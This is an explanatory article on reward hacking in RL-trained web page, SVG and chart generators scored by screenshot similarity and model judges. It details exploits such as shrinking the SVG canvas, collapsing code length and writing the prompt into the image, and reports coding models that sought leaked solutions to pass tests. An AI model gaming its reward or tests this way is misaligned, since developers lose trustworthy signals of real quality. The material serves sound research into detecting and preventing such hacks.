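# Reward hacking in interface-generating models trained against visual and model-based judges

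## How interface generators are trained against a score, and what counts as reward hacking

An interface generator is a model that writes the code for a web page, app screen or slide from a description or picture. Researchers have trained such models by reinforcement learning since at least 2023. The model writes some pages, a program scores each one, and training makes pages like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, stands in for what people want from a page, which nobody can compute directly. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what its designers wanted to measure, or while making it worse.

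Web pages are hard to score because most of these rewards are based on a screenshot. A screenshot leaves out much of what matters, such as whether a button does anything or whether a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud to blind users) can find it.

The task has two versions. In copying, the model gets a screenshot of a finished design and writes code to reproduce it, so the reward can be how closely the result resembles the target. When the model builds from a written brief instead, there is no target, so another model usually judges the result by looking at a screenshot of it.

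An alternative to training against a score is imitation, which means collecting designs with their code and training the model to reproduce the code. *IR4RL* (2026) notes that many different programs draw the same page, so imitation can penalise a program that draws the target accurately but differs from the reference. Real code is also messy. In *WebRenderBench*, Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the raw code of crawled company websites, and its layout score on the simplest pages fell from 8.4 to 4.1 out of 100. The same model trained against a score reached 33.1. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training against a score, because the layout measure was itself the largest part of the reward. CLIP similarity, a measure of how alike two images look that was not part of the reward, rose only from 70.0 to 72.4 on a broader set of pages.

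### The loop, step by step

Rendering a page means running its code in a browser. The browser builds the DOM, an internal tree of the page's elements, from which a script can read sizes, positions and text. It then paints the visible page, which a script can save as a screenshot. A screenshot records only the page's pixels at one moment. The DOM contains more information, but finding a button in it doesn't show what clicking that button does.

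Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, describe a complete run for the written-brief task, on a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters:

1. A program draws a brief from a collection of 6,667 website tasks.
2. The model writes 16 different websites for that one brief. (Generation involves chance, so they differ.) It fills in the variable parts of a ready-made template and leaves the plumbing alone.
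3. A script checks the files, installs and builds each site, opens it in a browser and takes screenshots. A site that fails on the way gets a reward of 0.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the screenshots together with the brief and gives a score from 0 to 5. The site earns another 0.1 if the logs show no errors, and 0.1 if the model wrote out its reasoning in the required format.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring sites more likely and the worse ones less likely. Then the loop starts again, for 400 updates.

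A model looking at pictures awards 5 of the possible 5.2 points. The 0.1 points for running without errors don't catch a dead button either, because a button with no code behind it raises no error. Jiang and colleagues note that a visually perfect interface can hide broken event handlers (the code that responds to a click), but they considered a GUI agent, a model that operates the page by mouse and keyboard, too expensive and unreliable to use during training.

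They did use one for the final test. The share of sites that rendered properly rose from 31% to 96%, and functional success rose from 1.6% to 29.2%. Most of the functional gain came before reinforcement learning, from a warm-up by imitation on 600 examples that reached 20.1% on its own. The small trained model scored 3.94 out of 5 on appearance, the highest of sixteen models, though the other fifteen all date from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second at 3.90, but its functional success was 57.7%, about twice as high. The same GPT-4o that judged appearance in this test had also supplied the reward during training.

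Reinforcement learning suits this setting partly because it needs only a score, whereas ordinary training requires calculating how a small change in the code would change the score, which can't be done through a browser. Rendering is slow, though, so researchers initially tried to avoid it. Soselia, Saifullah and Zhou (2023), in *Learning UI-to-Code Reverse Generator Using Visual Critic Without Rendering*, trained a second model to predict from the code alone which of four similarity bands a page would fall into, and used the prediction as the reward.

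Most current systems render the page, but they differ in what they score. *InterWebCoder* (2026) combines the share of functional checks a page passes with its visual similarity to a reference. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a visual correction from a GUI assessor's score. A browser game can look finished in every screenshot and still be unplayable, so *CogEvol* (2026), which generates interactive teaching pages, bases 0.3 of its reward on what happens when a scripted browser operates the controls.

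### What the update learns from four pages

All of these systems except the one from 2023 make the update in step 5 with some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the other answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. If page *i* gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

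Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in that page's code, and a negative one lowers it. The standard method restrains these changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

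Take a group of four pages for one brief.

| Page | What it is like | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best-looking, buttons dead | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| B | Ordinary, buttons work | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | Ordinary, buttons work | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | Plain, buttons work | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.7, so the distances from it are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04)/4, about 0.141, and 0.2 divided by 0.141 is 1.41. (Dividing by the full group size is the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less gets ±1.22 here, and the lesson is the same.)

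Basic GRPO gives every token of a page the same advantage, so training makes all of page A's code more likely. It reinforces the lines that draw a button that does nothing as strongly as the lines that draw an attractive header. Pages B and C contribute nothing to the update. All of page D's code becomes less likely, including the code for its working buttons.

One such group has little effect, because the prettiest page in the next group may have working buttons, and the two updates then cancel. But under a token cap, such as the 8,192 tokens per answer that Jiang and colleagues set, tokens used to make a form work can't be used to style it. Pretty pages will then be nonfunctional slightly more often than chance would predict, which is enough to shift the model toward pages that don't work over hundreds of updates.

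If a script had clicked the buttons and set page A's reward to zero, the advantages would have been −1.66, +0.79, +0.79 and +0.09, and the same pages would have trained the model in nearly the opposite direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small score differences, even when they are unreliable. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce exactly the same advantages as those in the table above, so a judge that can't reliably tell the pages apart still produces a full-strength update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since advantages are larger when a prompt's answers vary little in score. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For its slides, *CogEvol* avoids this by adding a jitter of ±0.03 to the advantages, which amounts to a small push in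 an arbitrary direction.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a score, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward, so on the four pages above, best-of-4 returns page A. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines the method this way and warns that it is prone to reward hacking as n increases. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) treats "rejection sampling" as another name for the same method. People also use that name when the highest-scoring answers become training data, as the Qwen Team did in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) with the best of four generated pages, scored by a judge that operates them.

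### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call a model's way of behaving a policy, π, and write J(π) for the average reward it earns. A proxy reward (the one in use) and a true reward (the one people care about) are hackable if two policies exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

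Switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the actual result worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is twice the work. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, cleaning fewer rooms can never score higher than cleaning more. A score can therefore safely leave out parts of a task, as long as the omitted parts together are never worth more than an included one.

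Skalse and colleagues also prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. Practically any reward written for a web page is therefore hackable. This means that some change in the model's behavior would raise the score while making the pages worse, but training may not lead to that change.

The older name for reward hacking is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends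 on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, which is roughly how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount.

For page generators it helps to keep three cases apart, because they need different repairs.

The mildest problem is a noisy score. A judge might give the same page 0.7 on one reading and 0.8 on the next, so some pages score highly partly by luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that with independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of any apparent gain is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. True quality still rises with the score, and averaging several readings reduces the noise.

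A score can also be accurate about what it measures while a property it doesn't measure gets worse. Page A is an example if the judge's only job was to rate looks, because it was the best-looking page. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a reward which covers only some of the relevant features can drive true reward arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include increasingly large sacrifices in other features as one feature improves. Repeating the same scoring won't help, so evaluators have to measure the missing property.

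In the third case, the exploited flaw, the score mismeasures what it is meant to measure, and training exploits the error. The Qwen Team found such a flaw in judges that read code and screenshots without operating the page. Models trained against these judges wrote ever longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. It describes hacking as optimization pressure accumulating on the bias while true quality stalls or falls. Its examples of bias include a preference for long answers and for answers that assert their own quality.

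The same dead button can fit either category. Suppose the judge uses a rubric, a written list of criteria that it scores one by one. If the rubric covers only appearance, whether the button works is an unmeasured property. If the rubric includes an item for working search, and the judge gives credit for it just because it sees a search box, the model has exploited a flaw in the judging.

Researchers disagree about whether a failure the score doesn't measure counts as reward hacking. *CARE* (2026) applies the term both when a rubric contains loopholes and when it fails to cover some new bad behaviour. The Qwen Team uses a narrower definition, at least for software repair tasks. It treats a wrong answer that passes weak tests as a passive false positive, and reserves "reward hacking" for cases where a model actively exploits something, such as a leaked solution.

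*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking as a drop in true reward below the starting policy's level, after optimizing a proxy that tracked the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The WebGen-R1 run doesn't count as hacking by this definition, because its starting model built sites that almost never worked (1.6%) and the trained model did far better. But when the starting model is this weak, the true reward has so little room to fall that almost no run could count as hacking. The verdict can also change if the comparison starts after the imitation warm-up.

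I think most of this is a disagreement about baselines.

Most of this looks like a disagreement about baselines.

A page generator can fairly be criticized for doing worse than it did before training or worse than its score suggests, but only the first meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. For WebGen-R1, the more informative baseline is the model after its warm-up, at 20.1%, and the trained model beat that too.

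### Optimization pressure

How much damage a flawed score does depends on how hard the process leans on it. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence between new behaviour and old: take outputs of the new process, work out how many times likelier each has become than under the original model, and average the logarithms. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had assumed, an exact value. For a model with two equally likely outputs the true figure never passes log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when any single output is very improbable, which should hold for whole web pages.

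A cruder calculation shows why the best of 4 is fairly tame. Suppose the original model stumbles on a trick that fools the judge once in 10,000 pages. Best-of-4 can return it at most about 4 times in 10,000, because the trick has to be among the four candidates first. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. When the trick turns up in a group it wins, the next version of the model produces it slightly more often, and later groups are likelier to contain it. (Repeated rounds of rejection sampling with retraining in between would compound in the same way.)

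The classic measurements are those of Gao and colleagues from 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they appointed one large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, and optimized text answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

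best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α captures the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Going from n = 4 to n = 1,000 roughly triples d, so the damage term weighs about three times as heavily against the gain. They fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more training data softened the decline.

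The two formulas do not rank the methods. Best-of-n both improves answers and makes them worse faster per unit of KL than reinforcement learning does, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two. The methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and best-of-4 is safer because it stops optimizing early. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares exploitation through training with exploitation through selection, also acknowledges that its main case material did not come from a controlled comparison.

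In the 2022 experiments, adding a KL penalty to limit reward hacking worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though this result may depend on the settings. Laidlaw and colleagues are more hopeful about penalties in general and prove that a suitable one guarantees a lower bound on the true reward, but they favour a different measure of distance. Builders of page generators haven't settled on an approach. Jiang and colleagues kept a small KL penalty, while *WebGen-Agent* (2025) removed it so that the model could adapt more freely to the reward, which would also allow more hacking if the reward were flawed.

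Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains against model judges with rubrics, the gold score in a medical run peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined over the remaining 360 steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school mathematics problems rising and then falling as n grows in best-of-n sampling, with no training. This pattern doesn't always occur. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve, including steady improvement and immediate decline. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for winning head-to-head comparisons but is still open to hacking.

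Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 curves to cover a model that actively manipulates its score, because their models were too weak to do this. The Qwen Team's coding models in 2026 were strong enough. In 4.3% of attempts at software repair tasks, the models searched for the finished solution, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

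## Scoring a copy of a given design by screenshot similarity

A copy can be scored by comparing its pixels, general look, text position or code with those of the target design. Each of these comparisons gives high scores to some pages that no designer would accept.

### Comparing pixels

The simplest similarity reward uses mean squared error (MSE), which squares the difference between the two screenshots at each pixel and averages the results over the page. For a purely black-and-white page, this is the share of pixels that differ.

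Most of a web page is background, so a blank page can match most of a design's pixels. If ink (text, lines and icons) covers 8% of a page, a blank white page matches 92% of its pixels. If a model writes every word but places the text slightly off, so that none of its ink lands on the target's ink, only 84% match, because 8% of the pixels lack ink they should have and another 8% have ink they shouldn't. Drawing the text scores higher than leaving the page blank only if more than half of the ink lands in the right spot. That's hard, because the strokes of ordinary body text are a pixel or two wide, and a heading that is one line too tall pushes everything below it down.

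Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to write SVG, a code format for drawings made of shapes. Their pixel reward is meant to give less weight to large uniform areas. It first shifts and scales both pictures to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then computes

R = 1 − (mean squared difference), limited to the range from −1 to 1

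For the page with 8% ink, the two versions work out as follows.

| Page | Matching pixels | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 1 |
| Blank white page | 92% | 0 |
| All ink drawn, half of it in the right place | 92% | −0.09 |
| All ink drawn, none of it in the right place | 84% | −1 |

(A blank picture has no variance to divide by. The 0 assumes that the code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as such code usually does.)

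The blank page no longer scores 92%, but it still scores higher than the page with misplaced text. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so for a group made up of the exact copy, the blank page and the fully misplaced page, it computes the same advantages from both columns (+1.22, 0 and −1.22). Rodriguez and colleagues only subtract the mean, so the wider gaps did produce larger updates in their training.

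Giving credit for near misses helps more. The second pixel reward from Rodriguez and colleagues extracts the shapes' outlines, then thickens and blurs them, so a line that is a few pixels off still overlaps its target. The problem is also smaller for a model that already draws roughly the right thing. The same training ended with an MSE of 4.4 after a warm-up by imitation and 14.2 without one. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report any model that learned to return blank pictures, and the warm-up is probably part of the reason.

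Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. For each window it computes

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The score for the page is the average over all windows.

A window that is white in both images scores 1. Where the target has text and the copy has nothing, the covariance is 0 and the window scores close to 0. A blank page therefore scores roughly the share of the target's windows that contain no ink, which is less than 92% but still high for a design with a lot of white space. Misaligned text also has a covariance near 0, so it scores hardly more than missing text. A model can score well with little effort by matching the large areas and neglecting the small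 text.

### Comparing the general look

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. Two pictures count as similar if the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is close to 1. CLIP, a common choice, was trained on pictures with captions, so pictures that fit the same caption get similar embeddings. DINO was trained on pictures alone, to produce matching embeddings for differently cropped and distorted versions of the same picture.

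Both networks are largely insensitive to small shifts. This solves the problem of misplaced strokes, but a small shift in a chart or table can change its meaning. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a chart whose DINO similarity to its target is above 0.99 even though the colour bar, y-axis and bubble positions are wrong. A model can exploit an embedding-based score by matching the target's overall look while getting the details wrong.

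CLIP is particularly weak at comparing small text. The version in Lai and colleagues' experiments takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide page to that size leaves 16-pixel letters less than 2 pixels tall, so wrong words look much like right ones.

*UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with a model judge on Design2Code, a benchmark of 484 real web pages. Two of the models tested had CLIP scores of 77.8 and 79.0, but the judge accepted 41.9% of the first model's pages and 79.3% of the second's. Part of this contrast comes from the scales, because the judge accepts a page that gets at least 80 points out of 100, and such a cut-off can turn a modest difference in points into a large difference in acceptance. Still, CLIP scores ranged only from 77.8 to 81.6 across all six models.

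Embedding-based scores can also make a result look better than it is. On a test set of icons, Rodriguez and colleagues' larger model got worse after reinforcement learning on both pixel measures (SSIM fell from 88.3 to 81.6), while its DINO score rose from 85.2 to 90.0. They attribute the drop to the icons' thin black lines, where a small misalignment changes many pixels, and this fits the arithmetic above. But the higher DINO score wasn't independent evidence of improvement, because the reward included DreamSim, a similarity measure built from three networks, one of which is a DINO network. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that wasn't in the reward, improved only from 13.4 to 12.1 (lower is better).

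### Comparing text blocks and code

Design2Code also matches blocks of text between the two pages and scores how much of the text has a counterpart, how well the words agree, and how close the positions and colours are. The two models whose CLIP scores differed by 1.2 points differed by 4.9 points on position, but their text scores were almost the same, at 91.6 and 91.5. Because these measures depend on blocks of text, a page with all the words in place but no photographs, icons or dividing lines can score well on them.

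A scorer can also compare the code without rendering anything. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct pieces that two programs share by the number that occur in either. Like imitation, it penalises a correct page that is written differently, and it also gives credit for the boilerplate that most pages share.

Lai and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model twice, once with a variant of Jaccard similarity as the reward and once with their own layout-based reward. On pages of low to medium complexity, the Jaccard-trained model had the higher code overlap, 51.4 against 44.8. On the simplest pages, its layout score was 15.9, less than half the other model's 33.1. The two models' CLIP scores were nearly identical, at 72.33 and 72.35.

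For tables, researchers often use tree-edit-distance similarity (TEDS), which is based on the number of changes needed to turn one table's structure and contents into the other's. One wrong digit in a large table barely lowers the score, however much it matters to the reader. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a table with wrong numbers and a wrong header hierarchy has a TEDS of 0.92.

Designers can mix measures to try to avoid these problems. *1D-Bench* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses LPIPS, with SSIM and cues from text and layout added. It averages this similarity over only the pages that render, then multiplies the average by the share of pages that do. For example, GLM-4.6V's rendered pages had an average similarity of 77.0, but only 6.8% of its pages rendered, so its final score was 5.2.

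If Xu and colleagues' scoring program can't compute one of the measures, it leaves that one out and gives its weight to the others. This is a sensible fallback in a benchmark but would be risky in a reward, because a model in training could benefit from any output that makes the strictest measure impossible to compute. Xu and colleagues don't report this happening. They did try reinforcement learning on the similarity score, but the score showed no sustained rise and the model hardly changed from its starting point, so the run provides little evidence about hacking either way.

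### Three hacks in vector graphics

The clearest observed hacks of similarity rewards come from Rodriguez and colleagues' work on drawings. Three shortcuts appeared when they trained their models for 500 steps, with 64 attempts at each picture and no KL penalty.

The first involved the size of the canvas. An SVG file declares its coordinate area in a setting called the viewBox. The scoring program used this setting to decide how large to render the drawing, then shrank the target to match. The model learned to declare a tiny area, such as 1 by 1, which removed nearly all the detail from both pictures and made the image reward artificially high. The fix was to render every drawing at the target's size and proportions, whatever its code declared.

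In the second case the code became shorter and shorter until the model's output collapsed and was unusable. The cause was a reward for compact code. With L for the length of the generated code and T for the length of the target's code, it was

R_length = 1 − (max(0, L − T/2) / T)²

Under this formula, a drawing as long as the original gets 0.75, and anything half that length or shorter gets 1, including an empty file. (Rodriguez and colleagues describe the reward as still rising below half length, which doesn't match the formula they print.) The model went far below half length, which nothing in this term discourages.

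They first tried giving a fixed −1 to anything under half length. Giving the length term a weight of only 0.1 early in training and increasing it gradually was more stable. At a weight of 0.1, halving the code of a correct drawing gains 0.025. The flaw is still in the formula, so the gradual increase presumably works because the model can draw well by the time the weight goes up, and cutting code would then lose more image reward than it gains.

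The third hack appeared when the model drew from a written description. The reward used CLIP to compare the picture with the prompt, and the model wrote the prompt into the picture, which CLIP scored as a close match. Rodriguez and colleagues now remove such text before rendering and have added a large vision-language model as a second scorer.

They suggest that their training method would extend "in principle" to web pages but didn't test this, so how far the hacks carry over has to be inferred.

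The canvas trick carries over most directly, because a web page also affects the size of its own screenshot. A full-page screenshot is as tall as the page's content, and Xu and colleagues' program, for example, resizes the browser window to fit the generated page. If a scorer shrinks the target to match the screenshot, a page one pixel high could exploit it in the same way as the tiny viewBox. The trick fails if the scorer keeps the target at its original size. Developers can check which method their scorer uses by reading a few lines of its code.

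The collapse in length could happen with any reward that favors brevity. Few rewards for web pages do, and the judges that the Qwen Team studied instead pushed models towards ever longer code. The risk is greatest early in training, when a model can shorten its output much more easily than it can improve it.

A model has little reason to write the prompt into the picture when copying a design, since the target already determines which words belong on the page. It could do so when working from a written brief, if the reward compares the screenshot with the brief. That would be harder to fix, because a scorer can't delete the text from a web page and still judge the page.

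An image also captures almost everything about a drawing, but not about a web page, so web pages can fail in ways these experiments could not have shown.

### A reward model that lists the differences

With the loopholes repaired, the choice of measure made little difference to Rodriguez and colleagues' drawings. They compared seven combinations of pixel, embedding and length rewards, and every one raised SSIM from 78.4 to between 87.9 and 88.5. However, these figures come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each run, so they don't show whether a run kept its gains or later declined.

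Liu and colleagues found much larger differences. They trained a model to copy charts under several rewards and tracked the reward during training. With a text-based reward and with DINO, the score rose quickly and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that has learned all it can produces the same curve. Results on separate benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives the average scores out of 100 after training with each reward.

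| Task and starting model | Before | DINO | TEDS | Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | – | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | – | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| SVG drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | – | 91.6 |

Training on DINO similarity clearly helped with charts, so the claim that it raises the DINO score without improving the picture holds only for the other two tasks. On tables, the model ended 11.5 points below its starting level. That would count as reward hacking even under Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition, provided that DINO similarity tracked quality in the original model's output. The drop isn't very surprising, since tables consist almost entirely of exact text and numbers.

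TEDS failed in a different way. On one of the table benchmarks, the TEDS score rose slightly, from 78.9 to 79.2, but the edit distance, which counts errors in the text, rose from 23.2 to 31.6. A second embedding wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem with DINO. After DINO training on drawings, CLIP similarity rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.7, while SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9.

A web page contains headings and paragraphs as well as shapes and colours. I'd

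 expect a DINO reward to do more harm on pages that are mostly text.

Visual-ERM, the reward in the last column, is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that lists the differences between the target and the copy, rating the severity of each from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 340,000 pairs of pictures for which a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, had described the errors. The reward adds up the severities, divides by the largest total in the batch and subtracts the result from 1. If the largest total is 10, a chart with a missing axis label (2) and a reversed trend (3) gets 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Any output that renders gets another full point.

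This reward was also faster to compute than DINO similarity, taking 0.17 hours per training step instead of 0.24, because the DINO version had to cut large images into patches.

Visual-ERM is far from perfect at finding errors. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,335 picture pairs with known errors and measured F1, which falls both when a model misses errors and when it invents them. Under strict matching, Visual-ERM scored 42.1 out of 100, compared with 5.3 for the model it started from and 40.6 for Gemini-3-Flash. A model trained against it could therefore learn to make many kinds of error without being penalized, though the benchmark gains suggest that this hadn't become a serious problem by the end of these runs. Liu and colleagues argue that the same kinds of error occur in web pages, but they tested only charts, tables and drawings.

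### Scoring pages one by one or side by side

Yang and colleagues tested different rewards for generating web pages by continuing the training of a 9-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples, keeping the other settings the same. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the model ended up worse than it started on both benchmarks. When a vision-language model instead scored each page from 0 to 100, the result improved moderately. On the related task of correcting an existing draft, these absolute scores helped a little on synthetic pages but not consistently on real ones.

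Relative preference, in which the judge compares the pages in each GRPO group two at a time alongside the target, worked best. A page earns one point for each other page it beats and half a point for each tie, and a page that fails to render gets −1. The comparisons took 2.2% of the training time, since writing and rendering the pages take far longer.

GRPO already compares every score with the group's average, so a judge that scores every page ten points too high does no harm, whether it scores pages separately or compares them in pairs. Pairwise comparison lets the judge see both candidates at once, which makes small differences easier to detect. It also uses only the order of the candidates, so one erratic score of 95 can't dominate the update.

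But the comparison may overstate the relative method's advantage. Yang and colleagues gave their side-by-side judge extra training on 8,500 examples, which raised its agreement with people from 62% to 94%. The judge that gave absolute scores doesn't appear to have had this training, so some of the advantage may come from the training rather than the method. For the correction task, training and testing also overlap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the examples for the side-by-side judge and scored the final results.

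Other evidence suggests that the improvement is real. Four judges scored the final model 6 to 10 points higher than the version before reinforcement learning, and DINO similarity, which wasn't the reward, rose from 78.8 to 86.1. In a test of 69 edits to existing pages, human annotators gave the final model 4.87 out of 5 and the earlier version 4.60.

A model can match a screenshot by using CSS, the page's styling code, to pin every element to fixed coordinates, which is called absolute positioning. A page built entirely this way can look right at one window size but have a broken layout at another. Yang and colleagues checked whether their training had encouraged this and found that 0.7% of elements were absolutely positioned before reinforcement learning and 0.5% after.

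This is good evidence against that worry. The model already used absolute positioning occasionally, so training could have reinforced the habit, but it didn't grow. One likely reason is that working out exact coordinates from a screenshot is difficult, while the browser's normal layout rules put most things in roughly the right place.

The count could miss other layout choices that can make a page just as brittle, though, because fixed widths and heights, large margins that push an element into position, and manual line breaks don't count as absolute positioning. A percentage of elements can also be misleading, because a single absolutely positioned container may hold half the page. A more direct test would be to open the pages at several window widths, lengthen some of the text, and look for overlaps and cut-off content.

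### Measuring layout without a judge

Lai and colleagues' layout and style measure avoids both embeddings and model judges. It opens the generated page and the original in a browser and reads the positions, sizes and styles of their visible elements from the DOM. It then computes three scores:

- The position score pairs each element with a counterpart, by its text if it has any and otherwise by position and size. The pair gets nothing if the two elements lie in different regions of the page (left, centre or right, and top, middle or bottom). Otherwise the score falls steadily with the distance between them.
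- The group score counts how many elements line up with each element, as the items of a menu do. It gives credit only if the number is the same in both pages.
- The style score compares properties such as text colour, background colour, font size and the rounding of corners.

Repeated items count for less, so a list of fifty links doesn't outweigh the page's only heading. In training, position has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each.

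The measure matches elements on the rendered page, so it doesn't matter whether the two programs use the same tags or nest them in the same way. A page filled with one large picture of the design would score well on any comparison of screenshots, but it would score poorly on this measure because it has almost no elements to match.

This scoring method has its own loopholes. A model could write all the text in white on a white background. The positions and groups would still be correct, and if the style score is an equal average of the four properties above, the wrong text colour would lower the total reward by at most a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. A white box over the whole page might lower it even less, unless the script checks whether one element covers another. Lai and colleagues report neither trick, and a simple comparison of pixels would catch both. The sharp cut-offs are a separate weakness,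 because a menu with nine of its ten items gets no group credit.

The measure also needs the target page's code, which a designer's picture doesn't provide. Design tools can export a description of the elements, but these exports often contain errors, which is why Xu and colleagues built *1D-Bench* around them.

Combining the three scores into one reward worked better than using them separately. On the simplest pages, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a position score of 33.1 when trained on all three, 27.1 when trained on position alone and 16.0 when trained on style alone. Before training, fewer than a quarter of its elements matched one in the target, and training on the position score roughly doubled that share. A 7-billion-parameter model's position score rose from 13.1 to 33.6, above GPT-4.1-mini's 28.6.

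On the most complex pages, however, the larger model only improved from 1.8 to 2.4. On a separate test, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the page, the smaller model only improved from 72.4 to 75.0 and the larger one from 75.9 to 76.5. Lai and colleagues attribute these small gains to the test, whose pages are simple and whose questions don't fully capture layout and style. Part of the improvement in layout may also have been specific to the measure they trained on.

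## Scoring open-ended designs with a model judge

When a page is built from a written brief and there is no target image, a model judge usually scores it. The judge's designers have to decide what evidence to give it, whether it scores pages one at a time or compares them, and whether it follows a rubric.

### What the judge gets to see

Judging only the code takes the least work, because it doesn't require rendering the page. Code also contains information that a picture can't show, such as whether a button has a handler. But it's hard to tell from code what a page will look like, and a small error can leave the page empty. *WebVR* (Dai, Lai et al., 2026) observed that a judge that reads only code may give a high score even when the page is blank.

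A single screenshot shows what a visitor sees on arrival but misses anything further down the page or behind a tab, so it helps to take several. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's judge gets one screenshot each of the opening view, the full page, and the page after a script has opened the tabs, carousels and collapsed sections. It also gets the source code and any errors the browser logged. A video adds movement, such as an animation or a button's reaction to the mouse, but it takes longer to record and covers only scripted actions.

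Dai and colleagues compared these kinds of evidence on web pages. Their benchmark asks models to recreate 175 pages from screen recordings, a less open-ended task than building from a brief. For 50 cases, five interface design experts chose the better of two generated pages. Three judge models then assessed the pages from their code, a video or both. The table shows how often the models agreed with the experts, averaged over the three judges.

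| Judge's evidence | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

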